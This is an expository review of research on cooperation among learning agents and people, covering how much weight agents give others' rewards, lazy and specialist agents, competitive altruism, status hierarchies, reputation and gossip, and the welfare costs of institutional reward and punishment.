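A learning agent has to work out which of its actions led to its rewards, a problem called credit assignment. Sharing rewards makes this harder because much of an agent's reward then depends on what the others do. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, warn that the extra variation in reward can slow learning when an agent's actions have little effect on the others' rewards.

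A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose there are seven agents and their rewards vary independently, by the same amount, from one episode to the next. If an agent puts weight a on each of the six others, the variance of its objective is

1 + 6a²

times the variance of its own reward. That is about 2 times at a = 0.4 and 7 times at a = 1.

If the agent finds a slightly better way of picking apples, only its own reward rises. The improvement is the same size at any weight but is harder to detect when the objective varies more. The number of episodes needed to detect it rises in proportion to the variance, so an agent with a = 1 needs about 3.6 times as many as an agent with a = 0.4.

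Cleaning is different because it benefits the others. If it raises each of their rewards by e, it raises the agent's objective by 6ae, which grows with the weight. Relative to the random variation, measured by its standard deviation, the effect of cleaning is

6ae / √(1 + 6a²).

Raising a from 0.4 to 1 increases this ratio by about a third but reduces the same ratio for better picking by nearly half. A group needs agents that can both clean and pick, so a middle weight may let them learn the two skills fastest. The numbers are only illustrative, because agents that share an orchard don't have independent rewards.

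This advantage of intermediate weights depends on how long the agents train. Random variation slows learning but doesn't change which behaviour is best, so the disadvantage of equal weighting should shrink with enough training. None of these studies tests whether the best weight rises with longer training.

### Idle agents and specialists

Sharing rewards can also teach an agent to do nothing, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. Once the others are collecting apples, an agent with a team reward gets an equal share of the total whether or not it works, and it keeps only a small part of what its own work adds. If its clumsy attempts to help get in their way, its reward falls, so it may learn to stay out of the way before it learns to be useful.

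Idle agents can help the group. In Commons Harvest, even the best seven-agent groups collected fewer apples than a single agent did alone. Willis and colleagues point out that agents with a team reward would all have been better off if one had harvested as it did when alone while the other six waited in an empty corner.

Jaques and colleagues found that something similar can happen by accident. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to collect apples, and the group's return was very high because fewer agents were depleting the orchard. The researchers left these runs out of their main results. Without this check, one agent's failure to learn could be mistaken for restraint produced by a prosocial weight.

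Agents that specialize in work for the group may never harvest anything themselves. Willis and colleagues recorded one Clean Up group before and after it began sharing rewards. Before sharing, three agents cleaned at the start, left when apples appeared, and came back only when the apples had run out. After sharing began, one of the three cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and received its entire reward from the other agents' shares.

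This arrangement works in a fixed team but is riskier when groups keep changing, as they did in McKee and colleagues' experiments. Suppose 6 of the 30 agents in a population always clean and the other 24 never do. If five agents are drawn at random, about 30 per cent of the groups will have no cleaner, and their river will stay dirty. Uniform 90° populations produced many specialists, which McKee and colleagues describe as agents that keep to the same role however their group changes. Groups without a cleaner may be one reason why these populations did so badly in Clean Up.

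### Mixed rewards without a social dilemma

Games without a conflict between individual and group interests help separate problems of incentives from problems of learning. In a Stag Hunt, two agents each choose to hunt a stag or gather food. Hunting together is best for both, but hunting alone is dangerous. Unlike in a social dilemma, an agent that expects its partner to hunt has no reason to do anything else. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested whether prosocial agents are more likely to learn to hunt together.

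Suppose hunting together gives each agent a reward of 2, gathering always gives 1, and hunting alone gives −2. A selfish agent hunts only if it thinks its partner is at least 75 per cent likely to hunt. An agent that weighs its partner's reward equally with its own also counts the harm to a partner left to hunt alone, so it hunts if it thinks that likelihood is at least 37.5 per cent. Pairs of such agents therefore end up hunting together from a wider range of starting expectations.

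Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in this game the range of starting beliefs that leads to joint hunting grows as either agent becomes more prosocial, so no intermediate weight is best. An agent that cared only about its partner would hunt if there were any chance that the partner would too. The researchers tested only selfish agents and agents that weighted their own and others' rewards equally, because in more complicated games an agent that undervalues its own reward may harm itself more than it helps others.

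When two agents played this simple game, making one of them prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. In two-player grid games, one prosocial agent could help when the agents had to choose whether to let plants ripen, but it made little difference when they had to catch a stag that chased the nearest agent. In a group of five where everyone played with everyone else, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a five-player game where everyone's benefit depends on how hard the least hard-working agent works, groups still coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial. This is one of the traps that concern for others doesn't remove, since an agent that works harder alone lowers its own payoff and helps nobody.

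In *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Durugkar, Liebman and Stone studied agents that share a task but have their own preferences about how to do it. They mixed the task and preference rewards in different proportions and found that some mixtures did better than the task reward alone. They also proved that agents can reach an equilibrium with the best possible task reward even when their preferences don't fully match the task.

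A purely task-based reward already gives these agents the same goal, so the benefit of adding individual preferences can't come from resolving a conflict between agents. The benefit is consistent with the idea that some individual reward makes learning easier. But the preferences concern how to do the task, not who receives the reward, so the best mixture can't be converted into a prosocial weight for Harvest or Clean Up.

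### Combining altruism with fairness

A plain sum of rewards counts an extra apple equally whoever gets it, which leaves room for specialists that never eat. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replace rewards with their logarithms. If V_i is the total reward agent i can expect in the long run, with later rewards counting for less, the agent maximises

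log V_i + α × (sum of log V_j over the other agents).

A logarithm rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Going from 2 apples to 3 raises it by 0.41, while going from 20 to 21 raises it by only 0.05. Agents therefore gain more by helping those that have little.

For a small change in rewards, agent i weights agent j's gain at α × V_i/V_j relative to its own. At α = 0.7, an agent with 20 apples weights an extra apple at 2.8 if it goes to a neighbour with 5 apples, and at 0.7 if the neighbour also has 20. So α is the same as *a* only when agents earn equal amounts.

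Xu and colleagues first compared the two objectives in seven-agent Clean Up, with everyone's rewards weighted equally. Agents that maximised the sum of logarithms collected about 120 apples per episode, while those that maximised the plain sum collected about 40. With the plain sum, only two agents learned to harvest, and the rest cleaned or did nothing. Maximising the sum of logarithms produced both a more even division and a higher total, even though the plain sum measures the total directly.

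Xu and colleagues then varied α. With their main learning algorithm, groups collected the most apples at α = 0.7, fewer at 0.2 and the fewest at 1, so the best result came at an intermediate value below equal weighting. They suggest that agents don't coordinate the cleaning at low values and are less inclined to harvest for themselves at α = 1. With a second, less stable algorithm, the best value was 0.5, but returns fluctuated so much during training that the researchers call the results difficult to interpret.

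Training lasted only 300,000 time steps in total, compared with 18 million at each stage in Willis and colleagues' experiments. If shared rewards mainly slow learning down, short training would exaggerate the disadvantage of equal weighting. Each episode also lasted only 100 steps, and Xu and colleagues say apples grew back too fast for seven agents to make them scarce.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use separate settings for altruism and fairness. In a pair, each agent's objective is

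(α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where "own" and "other" are the two agents' future rewards. Here α measures selfishness, so a lower value means more concern for the partner. At ρ = 1 the objective is a plain weighted average, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality more. With α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, for example, an even split of 10 each counts as 10, but a split of 16 and 4 counts as 9.

The researchers compared pairs of these agents with other pairs in a version of Clean Up where cleaning failed half the time. They chose α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 after trying other values. Pairs with these weights earned an average of 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.18 for pairs that maximised their average reward and 0.12 for selfish pairs. Both agents in the pairs with these weights cleaned regularly in nine of the ten runs. In the pairs that maximised average reward, one agent did all the cleaning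 in every run and the other ate nearly all the apples.

In a pair, a selfishness of 0.3 gives the partner's reward 2.3 times the weight of the agent's own when the two earn the same. The comparison changes both altruism and fairness, so it doesn't show that the higher altruism caused the improvement.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues also varied the settings one at a time. As selfishness fell from 0.9 to 0.1 in Clean Up, agents cleaned more and shared the work more evenly. At extremely low selfishness, work and rewards both became much less evenly distributed. Stronger fairness made both distributions more even but had little effect on total cleaning.

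In a two-agent version of Harvest, the returns of selfish pairs fell late in training, and making the agents less selfish reduced or prevented this fall. In groups of five, a preference for fairness made little difference unless it was extremely strong. Selfish agents in Harvest often end up with similar rewards because they all deplete the same orchard, so there is less inequality for a fairness preference to correct.

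### Comparing the best weights

In the studies that add rewards directly, the best group results in Harvest and Clean Up came at a = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.85. All three are below equal weighting (a = 1), but none of these studies reports a clear fall in group results between its best value and 1. The clearest fall is in Xu and colleagues' experiments, where the weight applies to logarithms of rewards. The table gives each best weight as a value of a where possible.

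| Study and game | Scale | Best weight | Equivalent a | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues, Commons Harvest | Self-interest share | s = 0.29 | 0.4 | Sharp rise, then a plateau |
| Willis and colleagues, Clean Up | Self-interest share | s = 0.25 | 0.5 | Rise, then a plateau |
| Willis and colleagues, Externality Mushrooms | Self-interest share | No sharing needed | 0 | Slight fall as sharing increases |
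| McKee and colleagues, HarvestPatch | SVO angle | Uniform 90° | None | Highest return at the top of the scale, but very unequal |
| McKee and colleagues, Clean Up | SVO angle | Mixed, mean 75° | None | Apparent peak, but variety changes too |
| Jaques and colleagues, Harvest and Clean Up | Weight a | 0.85 | 0.85 | Unknown, only the best value reported |
| Peysakhovich and Lerer, two-player Stag Hunt | Share of weight on partner | 0.5, the higher of two values tested | 1 | In theory, joint hunting becomes more likely as the weight rises |
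| Xu and colleagues, Clean Up | Weight on logarithms | 0.7 or 0.5, depending on the algorithm | Same, if earnings are equal | Peak below equal weighting |
| Wei, Ogura and colleagues, Clean Up | Selfishness, with fairness added | 0.3 | 2.3, if earnings are equal | More cleaning as selfishness falls, but very unequal at the extreme |
| Wei, Ogura and colleagues, Harvest | Selfishness, with fairness added | 0.3 | 2.3, if earnings are equal | Smaller late fall in returns as selfishness decreases |

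## When does competition for status help the group?

A selfish agent may contribute as much as a prosocial one if generosity raises its status. But status is relative, so the agent has to give more than its rivals. Psychologists call this competitive altruism. It can raise contributions that are too low, but agents may keep trying to give more than each other after the group has enough.

### Generosity as a signal

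In *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas*, Hardy and Van Vugt start from costly signalling, the biological theory that an animal can prove its quality by bearing a burden that weaker rivals can't. A peacock with a huge tail must be healthy to have survived with it. Similarly, someone who earns £100 can give away £50, which someone who earns £40 can't match. Observers learn who would make a useful ally, and the giver recovers the cost later through higher status. *Multiple Reputations* describes this as a market, in which people compete for partners because opportunities to cooperate are limited.

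The signal works only if others can see it and it reliably reflects something they value. *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment* uses behaviour from an earlier experiment with people to simulate a game in which agents can fake their reputations. Cooperation survived in larger populations and over longer periods, but honest agents were worse off because dishonest ones deceived them.

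### Three experiments with students

Hardy and Van Vugt first put 66 students in groups of three and gave each student 100 pence to divide between a private fund and a group fund. They doubled the group fund and split it equally, so a contributor got back two thirds of each penny. In half the groups, members then saw what each of the others had given. Everyone rated the members' status, picked a leader and played a second round.

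When contributions were public, students who gave more received higher status ratings (a correlation of 0.60), and 82 per cent of the choices for leader went to the highest contributor. The correlation disappeared when contributions were private, and the highest contributor received only 36 per cent of the choices, about what chance would produce. In the second round, students gave an average of 68 pence in the public groups and 57 pence in the private ones.

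Some of the link between contributions and status arises because the questionnaire asked how good each member was at earning money for the group, which contributions show directly. The experimenters also paid only the ten highest earners, so most students gave up no real money.

The second experiment tested restraint. Each of 50 groups shared a pool of 500 pence, and members could take as much as they liked, but if the group took more than 500, nobody got anything. Everyone saw what the others had taken. Students who took less received much higher status ratings. When rated as future partners, those who took least averaged 5.8 out of 7, and those who took most averaged 3.2.

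Students took an average of 142 pence in the first round and 126 in the second. Hardy and Van Vugt attribute the fall to visibility, but they ran no private groups for comparison. The extra restraint may also have done little to help the groups. The average group's total fell from 426 pence to 378, which reduced the risk of exceeding the limit, but under the payment rule nobody received the money that was left.

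The third experiment tested whether status makes people more generous. The researchers randomly assigned some students to coordinate a group of four, although a computer actually chose the other three members' moves. Coordinators contributed 81 per cent of the time and ordinary members 65 per cent. Coordinators also had to report the group's results to the others, so they may have given more out of a sense of responsibility. Feeling higher in status accounted for only about a quarter of the effect.

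### Choosing partners in a simulation

A good record can also bring rewards without any formal rank. In *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* (Tsvetkova, 2021), 100 simulated agents play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Some always cooperate, some always defect, and the rest cooperate if enough of their partners do. In one version, each agent can replace one defecting partner per round, and a new link forms only if both agents agree. When reputations are visible, agents consider only candidates that have cooperated at least half the time.

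Partner choice in this model rewards acceptable conduct, because cooperators find better partners and defectors end up isolated. But the model leaves out competition to be the most generous, since an agent either cooperates or defects and can't be more generous than another cooperator. Having more partners also brings no extra reward, because the model averages each agent's payoff over its partners.

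### A prize for the top rank

A public good with diminishing returns shows what that competition can do. As in the earlier example, five agents have 20 units each, and total contributions of C produce a benefit of 10√C, which the game splits equally. Suppose one agent also wins a prize worth V for being the most generous, such as first choice of partners. Observers judge imperfectly, so an agent's chance of winning equals its share of total contributions. An agent that contributes c then maximises

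2√C − c + V × c/C.

When all five contribute equally, the last unit is just worth giving if

1/√C + 0.8V/C = 1.

The first term is the agent's return from the public good, and the second is the value of its better chance at the prize, which is first choice of partners. One agent wins the prize however much the group contributes, so the net gain in the table leaves it out.

| Value of the prize | Each agent gives | Total benefit | Net gain for the group |
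|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 10 | 9 |
| 7.5 | 1.8 | 30 | 21 |
| 25 | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| 52.5 | 9.8 | 70 | 21 |
| 112.5 | 20 | 100 | 0 |

A prize of 25 brings contributions to the best level for the group. With a prize of 112.5, agents give everything they have and the group gains nothing. Each agent has a one-in-five chance of winning, the same as if they all gave less. But an agent that stopped giving on its own would save 20 units and lose a chance of winning worth 22.5, plus about 2 units from the public good.

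Altruists who weigh others' welfare above their own can also over-contribute, but agents that weigh everyone equally contribute less when the public good becomes less useful. If its benefit halves to 5√C, they cut their total contributions from 25 to 6.25, the new optimum. Agents competing for a prize of 25 still contribute about 22 in total, for a net gain of 1.3, which is less than the 2.25 that selfish agents would gain with no prize.

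### Contributions that mainly serve as signals

People can also gain status by contributing inefficiently. Hardy and Van Vugt give the example of men in a Micronesian community who fish by torchlight even when other methods are more efficient. Torch fishing takes skill and many people can see it, so it advertises a man's ability and work ethic. In a Melanesian community, families serve turtle at feasts after a relative's death, and guests value the turtle most, presumably because turtle hunting is dangerous and takes a long time.

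In both cases, the group gets food, but the contributors give up more than necessary to provide it. The ethnographic accounts of these examples don't measure how much is lost. Potlatches, at which chiefs in north-western North America competed to give away food and luxury goods, are less clearly wasteful because the guests kept the gifts.

If observers in an orchard count only the apples an agent spares, the agent can gain status by sparing apples in a full patch, which doesn't help the group.

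### Flags instead of rankings

A designer can limit competition for status by changing what observers see. *Reputation-Based Information Design for Inducing Prosocial Behavior* (Reiffers-Masson and Sundaresan, 2019) models households that decide how much electricity to save. Each household weighs its own motivation to save, the cost of saving and how motivated others think it is. The electricity company can publish every household's consumption or put a green flag outside homes that meet a target.

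With full publication, every extra unit saved improves a household's reputation a little, whereas with flags, a household gets the whole reputational reward on reaching the target. Flags therefore give households just short of the target a strong reason to reach it, but those that have reached it gain nothing by saving more. Reiffers-Masson and Sundaresan show mathematically that revealing less can increase total saving.

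Flags can also prevent waste, because all five agents in the public goods example can earn one, while only one can rank first. Suppose an agent earns a flag by giving at least 5 units. If the flag is worth more than about 4 units to each agent, all five can settle on giving exactly 5. They have no reason to give more, even if the flag is worth 112.5 units. But the designer has to know the right target, and a flag is valuable only if observers think less of agents without one.

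### How small differences become lasting ranks

So far, rank has depended only on contributions. In practice, people also defer to those who already receive deference. Suppose two identical agents start with one point of standing each. At every step, an observer defers to one of them, with a probability equal to that agent's share of the points, and that agent gains a point. Whichever agent receives deference first has a two-thirds chance of receiving it next time. In the long run, the split settles at a stable value, but every value is equally likely. In half of such pairs, one agent ends up with more than three quarters of the deference. If observers tossed a fair coin each time, nearly every pair would end up close to even.

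Agent-based models of discussion groups contain a similar loop. An agent seems more competent when others accept its suggestions, so it gets more chances to speak and others accept more of what it proposes. Ranks emerge even though the agents don't differ in ability. If the agents belong to two visible categories, such as men and women, the ranking may happen to favour one category, and agents may come to believe that its members are more competent. This is more likely in small groups.

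*Agent-based computational models of reputation and status dynamics* (Grow and Flache, 2019) presents a model in which status differences emerge from the way reputations form. Its code is on CoMSES Net, so other researchers can change the rules and see whether the differences still appear. *Heuristics, Interactions, and Status Hierarchies* (Manzo and Baldassarri, 2015) reports that real hierarchies often become more unequal over time and only loosely reflect quality, but stop short of winner-take-all. Formal models reproduce this pattern by combining two mechanisms that partly offset each other.

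Reputation systems can produce unequal outcomes among equally trustworthy people. *Arbitrary Inequality in Reputation Systems* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants who started out equivalent ended up with very different amounts of trade once others could see how they had behaved in earlier exchanges. Those who happened to trade early gained a good reputation, so others chose them over people with no record, who then had fewer chances to build one.

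This feedback can weaken the incentive to be generous. *When does reputation lie?* (Dumas, Barker and Power, 2021) models people who perform costly public acts to show their quality. Prominent people of low quality can pass as high quality, while high-quality people who lack prominence may be unable to improve their standing. The paper builds on evidence from South India that more prominent people gain more from building a reputation. If rank already determines how others see a gift, high-ranking people can give less and low-ranking people gain little by giving more. The student coordinators gave more than ordinary members, though, so high rank doesn't always make people less generous.

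### Pecking orders among learning agents

Learning agents can develop ranks unrelated to generosity. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six agents to play Chicken. Agents meet in random pairs, and each plays "hawk" or "dove". When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets −2. Two doves each get 0, and two hawks each get −10. An agent sees only which opponent it is facing.

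Most groups developed a strict pecking order, in which each agent played hawk against those below it and dove against those above. Agents started with the same abilities, and their eventual ranks seemed arbitrary. The 300 groups produced 248 different patterns of dominance, and only 17 of these contained cycles, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. When Rachum and colleagues made it harder for agents to recognise their opponents, dominance relationships weakened.

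The order also persisted when most of the agents changed. A newcomer that plays hawk against a higher-ranked agent usually gets −10, so it learns to yield. When the researchers put two experienced agents in a group with four untrained ones, the newcomers typically reproduced 80 per cent of the original dominance relationships among their own four positions, compared with about half expected by chance.

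These ranks raise the group's average payoff. A hawk and a dove together earn 3, the highest total available to a pair, so agents in a strict pecking order average 1.5 per game. If agents couldn't recognise each other and all played hawk equally often, they would settle at playing it about 38 per cent of the time and earn an average of −0.8. But in a strict pecking order the top agent earns 5 per game and the bottom agent −2, so the bottom agent does worse than it would without ranks. Taking turns at playing hawk would produce the same total and give every agent an average of 1.5.

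Yielding to a stronger rival differs from restraint because the agent yields to avoid a fight. Rachum and colleagues gave their agents no shared goal, so the agents could not gain rank by contributing to one. They suggest adding shared goals in future work. In an orchard, a similar hierarchy might reduce fighting without protecting the apples, since a dominant agent could still pick them all.

### Does reputation make payoffs less equal?

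Partner choice could widen inequality by excluding agents with bad records. In Tsvetkova's model, paired cooperators get 5 each and paired defectors get 2 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator gets 8 and the cooperator gets 0. If half the agents cooperate and partners meet at random, cooperators average 2.5 and defectors 5. If reputation lets cooperators pair up with each other, they get 5 and defectors get 2. The gap widens from 2.5 to 3, but now the cooperators are ahead. If reputation leads everyone to cooperate, they all get 5 and the gap disappears.

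In the full simulation, reputation narrowed the spread of payoffs when agents met at random. When agents could choose their partners, it could widen the spread, mainly in populations with many persistent defectors. In both versions, reputation almost always made agents' earnings match their level of cooperation more closely.

Tsvetkova then reanalysed nine experiments with people. Under random matching, reputation narrowed the spread of payoffs in seven of eight comparisons. When people could choose partners, it widened the spread in 10 of 23, and the increase was statistically significant in only one experiment. In that experiment, participants without reputation information couldn't see their own partners' past choices, so they had little basis for excluding defectors. Making reputations visible therefore made more difference there than in games where people could already drop bad partners.

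*The emergence of inequality in social groups* also found mixed effects, with inequality higher in 9 of 15 comparisons when reputations were visible. It draws on several of the same experiments, so it adds little independent evidence. Its result for punishment was clearer, as groups whose members could punish each other had more unequal earnings in 10 of 11 comparisons.

Differences in setting may explain why these results seem to conflict with Frey and van de Rijt's. Most of the partner-choice experiments that Tsvetkova analysed limited how many partners a person could have, and everyone faced the same decision. In a market, a popular seller can take most of the customers. Tsvetkova also included only experiments with accurate information about past actions, so the findings may not apply where people learn about each other through rumour. Majewski and Giardini (2025), in *Realistic gossip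 in Trust Game on networks*, object that many studies of gossip assume nearly perfect information.

### Hostility towards the most generous

Most of these models assume that giving more never harms an agent's reputation, but people sometimes punish generosity. In public goods experiments where players can pay to fine each other, most fines go to free-riders, but a persistent minority of players fine generous contributors. When groups can vote to expel members, they expel the most generous as often as the worst free-riders.

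Group members can resent a very generous member for making the others look bad. They may also suspect a selfish motive, especially when the giver draws attention to the gift. The students in Hardy and Van Vugt's study showed no such hostility and preferred the most restrained members as partners, but they had no way to fine anyone.

We can add hostility to the prize example by subtracting 0.5 from an agent's payoff for every unit it gives above the others' average. If contributions start low, agents raise them only until nobody is willing to be the first to give more. The table shows the contribution levels at which they stop.

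| Value of the prize | Total contributions without hostility | Net gain | Total contributions with hostility | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 9 | 21 | 5.6 | 18 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 16 | 24 |
| 112.5 | 100 | 0 | 65 | 15 |

Hostility harms the group when the prize is too small, because it discourages contributions that the group still needs. When the prize is far too large, hostility reduces waste. Nobody pays the fine at these stopping points, because all five agents give the same amount. In a more varied group, the most generous agents would pay it, and fining them might also cost the others something.

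The Clean Up model of McKee and colleagues penalises agents slightly for cleaning more than average, but the penalty represents the agents' own dislike of being exploited, not observers' suspicion. A model of suspicion would need observers who judge why an agent gave as well as how much. If they discounted gifts made for show, those gifts would earn less status, which would have much the same effect as a smaller prize.

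## Who pays for restraint, and does more cooperation always raise welfare?

Status can reward an agent for holding back, but often the agent just takes a loss while others benefit. An early series of simulations measured this loss and found that gossip could shift much of it onto the agents that didn't hold back.

### A norm against robbery

*Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance* (Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci, 1998) simulates 50 agents searching for food on a 10 × 10 grid that always holds 25 items of food. Agents start with a strength of 40, lose 1 with every move and gain 20 from each item they eat. Food takes two steps to prepare, which gives neighbours time to attack. Each side loses 4 strength in an attack, and the attacker gets the food if it is stronger.

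Food that appears near an agent belongs to that agent. When no free food is nearby, "blind" agents attack any neighbour that has food, and "strategic" agents attack only if the neighbour isn't stronger. Norm followers also leave a neighbour alone if it is eating its own food, even when they could win the fight.

The researchers ran the model 100 times with each strategy, for 2,000 steps per run. They measured the average and standard deviation of the agents' strength, and the number of attacks.

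| Strategy everyone uses | Average strength | Spread | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4,287 | 1,443 | 9,235 |
| Strategic | 4,727 | 1,775 | 4,634 |
| Norm-following | 5,585 | 604 | 3,018 |

As a group, agents did best when everyone followed the norm. But when half the population followed it and the other half were strategic cheaters, the cheaters' average strength was 5,897 and the norm followers' was 2,634. Norm followers passed up food that belonged to weaker cheaters, while cheaters took food from any norm follower they could beat. The cheaters also ended up stronger than agents in a population where everyone followed the norm.

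### Moving the cost onto the cheaters

Castelfranchi and colleagues then let norm followers remember who had attacked them. If another agent attacks a norm follower that is eating its own food, the norm follower marks the attacker as a cheater and stops respecting its property. In a further version, norm followers also copy these marks from neighbours they haven't marked as cheaters.

Sharing the marks lets norm followers identify cheaters after far fewer attacks. With 25 cheaters and 25 norm followers, it takes 625 attacks for every norm follower to learn who every cheater is from its own experience. With sharing, 25 attacks could be enough.

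In *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, Hales (2002) rebuilt the model with agents that act one at a time, so several can't attack the same victim at once. The table compares average strength in the two versions.

| What norm followers know | Original: cheaters | Original: norm followers | Original: everyone | Hales: cheaters | Hales: norm followers | Hales: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
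| Nothing | 5,897 | 2,634 | 4,266 | 5,384 | 2,800 | 4,092 |
| Own experience | 5,973 | 3,764 | 4,869 | 5,329 | 2,870 | 4,100 |
| Own experience and gossip | 4,968 | 4,734 | 4,851 | 4,317 | 3,880 | 4,099 |

Gossip helped norm followers in both the original simulation and Hales's version. Memory without gossip helped them considerably in the original but hardly at all in Hales's version, so its benefit seems to depend on how the agents take their turns. Castelfranchi and colleagues also report that without gossip, norm followers never caught up with cheaters, even on crowded grids.

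The population averages show that gossip mainly redistributed strength, which changed who bore the burden of restraint but left the population no better off. In Hales's version, gossip added about 1,010 to the average norm follower's strength and took about the same from the average cheater's. The mixed population was still no stronger on average than one made up entirely of strategic agents, which scored 4,134.

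Punishing a cheater is also profitable in this model, because a successful attacker loses 4 and gains food worth 20. Saam and Harrer (1999) object in *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies* that this isn't really a sanction. They argue that the norm never applied to the cheaters, so the norm followers are the ones who break it when they take a cheater's food.

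Profitable punishment can also spread too far when reputations are wrong. Hales gave reputations to whole groups, so that one attack permanently marked every member of the attacker's group as a cheater. With all the cheaters in one group and all the norm followers in another, the norm followers did better, at 4,559 to 3,730. But after Hales swapped one pair of agents between the groups, both groups soon had bad reputations and nearly everyone behaved like a cheater. The norm followers fell behind again, at 3,993 to 4,146.

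### Cooperation and welfare

The cooperation rate is the share of choices that are cooperative. Welfare is the total payoff of all agents minus all spending on rewards, punishment and monitoring. Cooperation can rise while welfare falls if persuading the last few defectors takes a lot of spending.

Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, compared cooperation and social welfare in a population of 50 agents that tend to copy others who earn more. The agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Some cooperators also give up 1 point to punish partners that defect or, in a separate model, to reward partners that cooperate.

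Punishment usually led to more cooperation than reward did, but to lower welfare. Welfare tended to fall further as punishment took more points from the target for each point the punisher gave up. Suppose a punisher gives up 1 point to take 3 from its target. Without punishment, a cooperator and a defector get −1 and 2, for a total of 1. If the cooperator punishes the defector, they get −2 and −1, for a total of −3.

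Part of the advantage of reward comes from assuming that the recipient gains more than the giver loses. If an agent gives up 1 point to give its partner 3, two cooperators that reward each other end up with 3 points each instead of 1. Rewarding is then a second donation game that increases the total payoff whenever agents play it. A reward that only moved a point from one agent to another wouldn't increase the total.

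Han and colleagues also modelled an outside institution that pays for the incentives. Rewards and punishments of the same size led to the same level of cooperation, but rewards kept welfare positive over a much wider range of settings. When the institution delivered 0.7 units of reward for each unit it spent, welfare was highest with a reward of about 1.2, which produced about 50 per cent cooperation. Larger rewards produced more cooperation but wasted more money, because the institution had to pay every cooperator.

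For punishment that removed 3 units per unit spent, the highest reported welfare came at a penalty of about 1.6, with about 80 per cent cooperation. This is hard to reconcile with the model's payoffs. At 80 per cent cooperation, agents would average 0.8 before punishment. The penalties and the cost of imposing them would subtract 0.2 × (1.6 + 0.53), leaving 0.37. At full cooperation, agents would average 1, with no punishment to subtract.

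A high total can also hide large inequalities. Saam and Harrer added inheritance to the food model and let one child receive 90 per cent of its parents' combined strength. The norm protected whatever the heirs had. Agents that followed it had an average strength of 7,404, compared with 4,852 for blind attackers, but strength also varied more among them, with a spread of 11,392 compared with 7,662.

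### How much should an institution spend?

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, worked out the best level of spending mathematically for the donation game and the public goods game. When rewards lose some value before reaching their recipients, the best reward is either zero or close to the amount that cancels the advantage of defecting. In a donation game with 100 agents, where helping costs the helper 1 and gives the recipient 3, that amount is about 1.03.

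The best level of punishment was often zero. To show a case where some punishment was worthwhile, Nguyen and colleagues set the benefit of helping at 25 times what the helper gave up. Their formula also implies that in a population of 100, reward beats punishment when both are equally efficient, even if each unit spent changes the target's payoff by only about 0.09.

But their measure of welfare counts only periods when the population contains both cooperators and defectors, so it leaves out full cooperation, when punishment costs nothing and rewards cost the most. This makes punishment look worse than it would in a population that cooperates most of the time. A similar omission might explain the 80 per cent result from 2024, although Han and colleagues define welfare over all states of the population.

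The same model can show what it costs to raise cooperation from 90 to 99 per cent. If ω is the target share of cooperation, N the number of agents and β how strongly agents prefer to copy those with higher payoffs, each cooperator must receive at least

c + b/(N − 1) + ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / (β(N − 1)).

The institution spends this amount divided by a, the share of its spending that reaches the recipient. (The printed formula omits this division for the first two terms.) Suppose N = 100, b = 3, c = 1, β = 0.1 and a = 0.5, so half the spending on rewards is lost. The table gives long-run averages for the whole population, after subtracting the full cost of the incentives. In the last column, the institution penalizes defectors instead of rewarding cooperators. The penalty is the same size as the reward, and the institution spends twice what the defector loses.

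| Cooperation | Size of reward or penalty | Welfare with rewards | Welfare with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.03 | 48 | −55 |
| 80% | 1.17 | 66 | 90 |
| 90% | 1.25 | 67 | 142 |
| 95% | 1.33 | 64 | 170 |
| 99% | 1.49 | 50 | 194 |

With rewards, raising cooperation from 90 to 99 per cent adds nine cooperators, who produce 18 more units of welfare. But the loss from paying rewards rises by about 35 units, so total welfare falls by about 17. Most of the extra loss comes from paying a larger reward to the 90 agents that were already cooperating.

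With penalties, the same increase in cooperation raises welfare from 142 to 194, because there are fewer defectors to punish. More cooperation can therefore lower or raise welfare, depending on whether the institution rewards cooperators or punishes defectors.

Neither column includes the cost of monitoring. If it cost 0.5 to check each agent, every welfare figure would be 50 lower, which would wipe out the benefit of rewards at 99 per cent cooperation. Unlike the cost of penalties, this cost wouldn't fall as defectors became rarer, since every agent would still need checking.

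### Punishment among learning agents

Institutions in these models punish because the modeller programs them to. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023), agents instead have to learn whether punishing is worthwhile. Five agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. After every round, depending on the experiment, agents can punish their own partner (direct punishment), an agent from another pair (third-party punishment), or both.

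Every agent can see the others' reputation scores. A score rises by 1 for cooperating and by 2 for punishing a defector, and falls by 1 for defecting and by 3 for punishing a cooperator. In half the experiments, agents use these scores to choose a partner at the start of each episode. Several agents may choose the same partner, so a good reputation can lead to more games.

An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. At first, agents got 7 points back for punishing a defector, so their net loss was 3. Under all three forms of punishment, with or without partner choice, the agents didn't learn to punish and ended up defecting.

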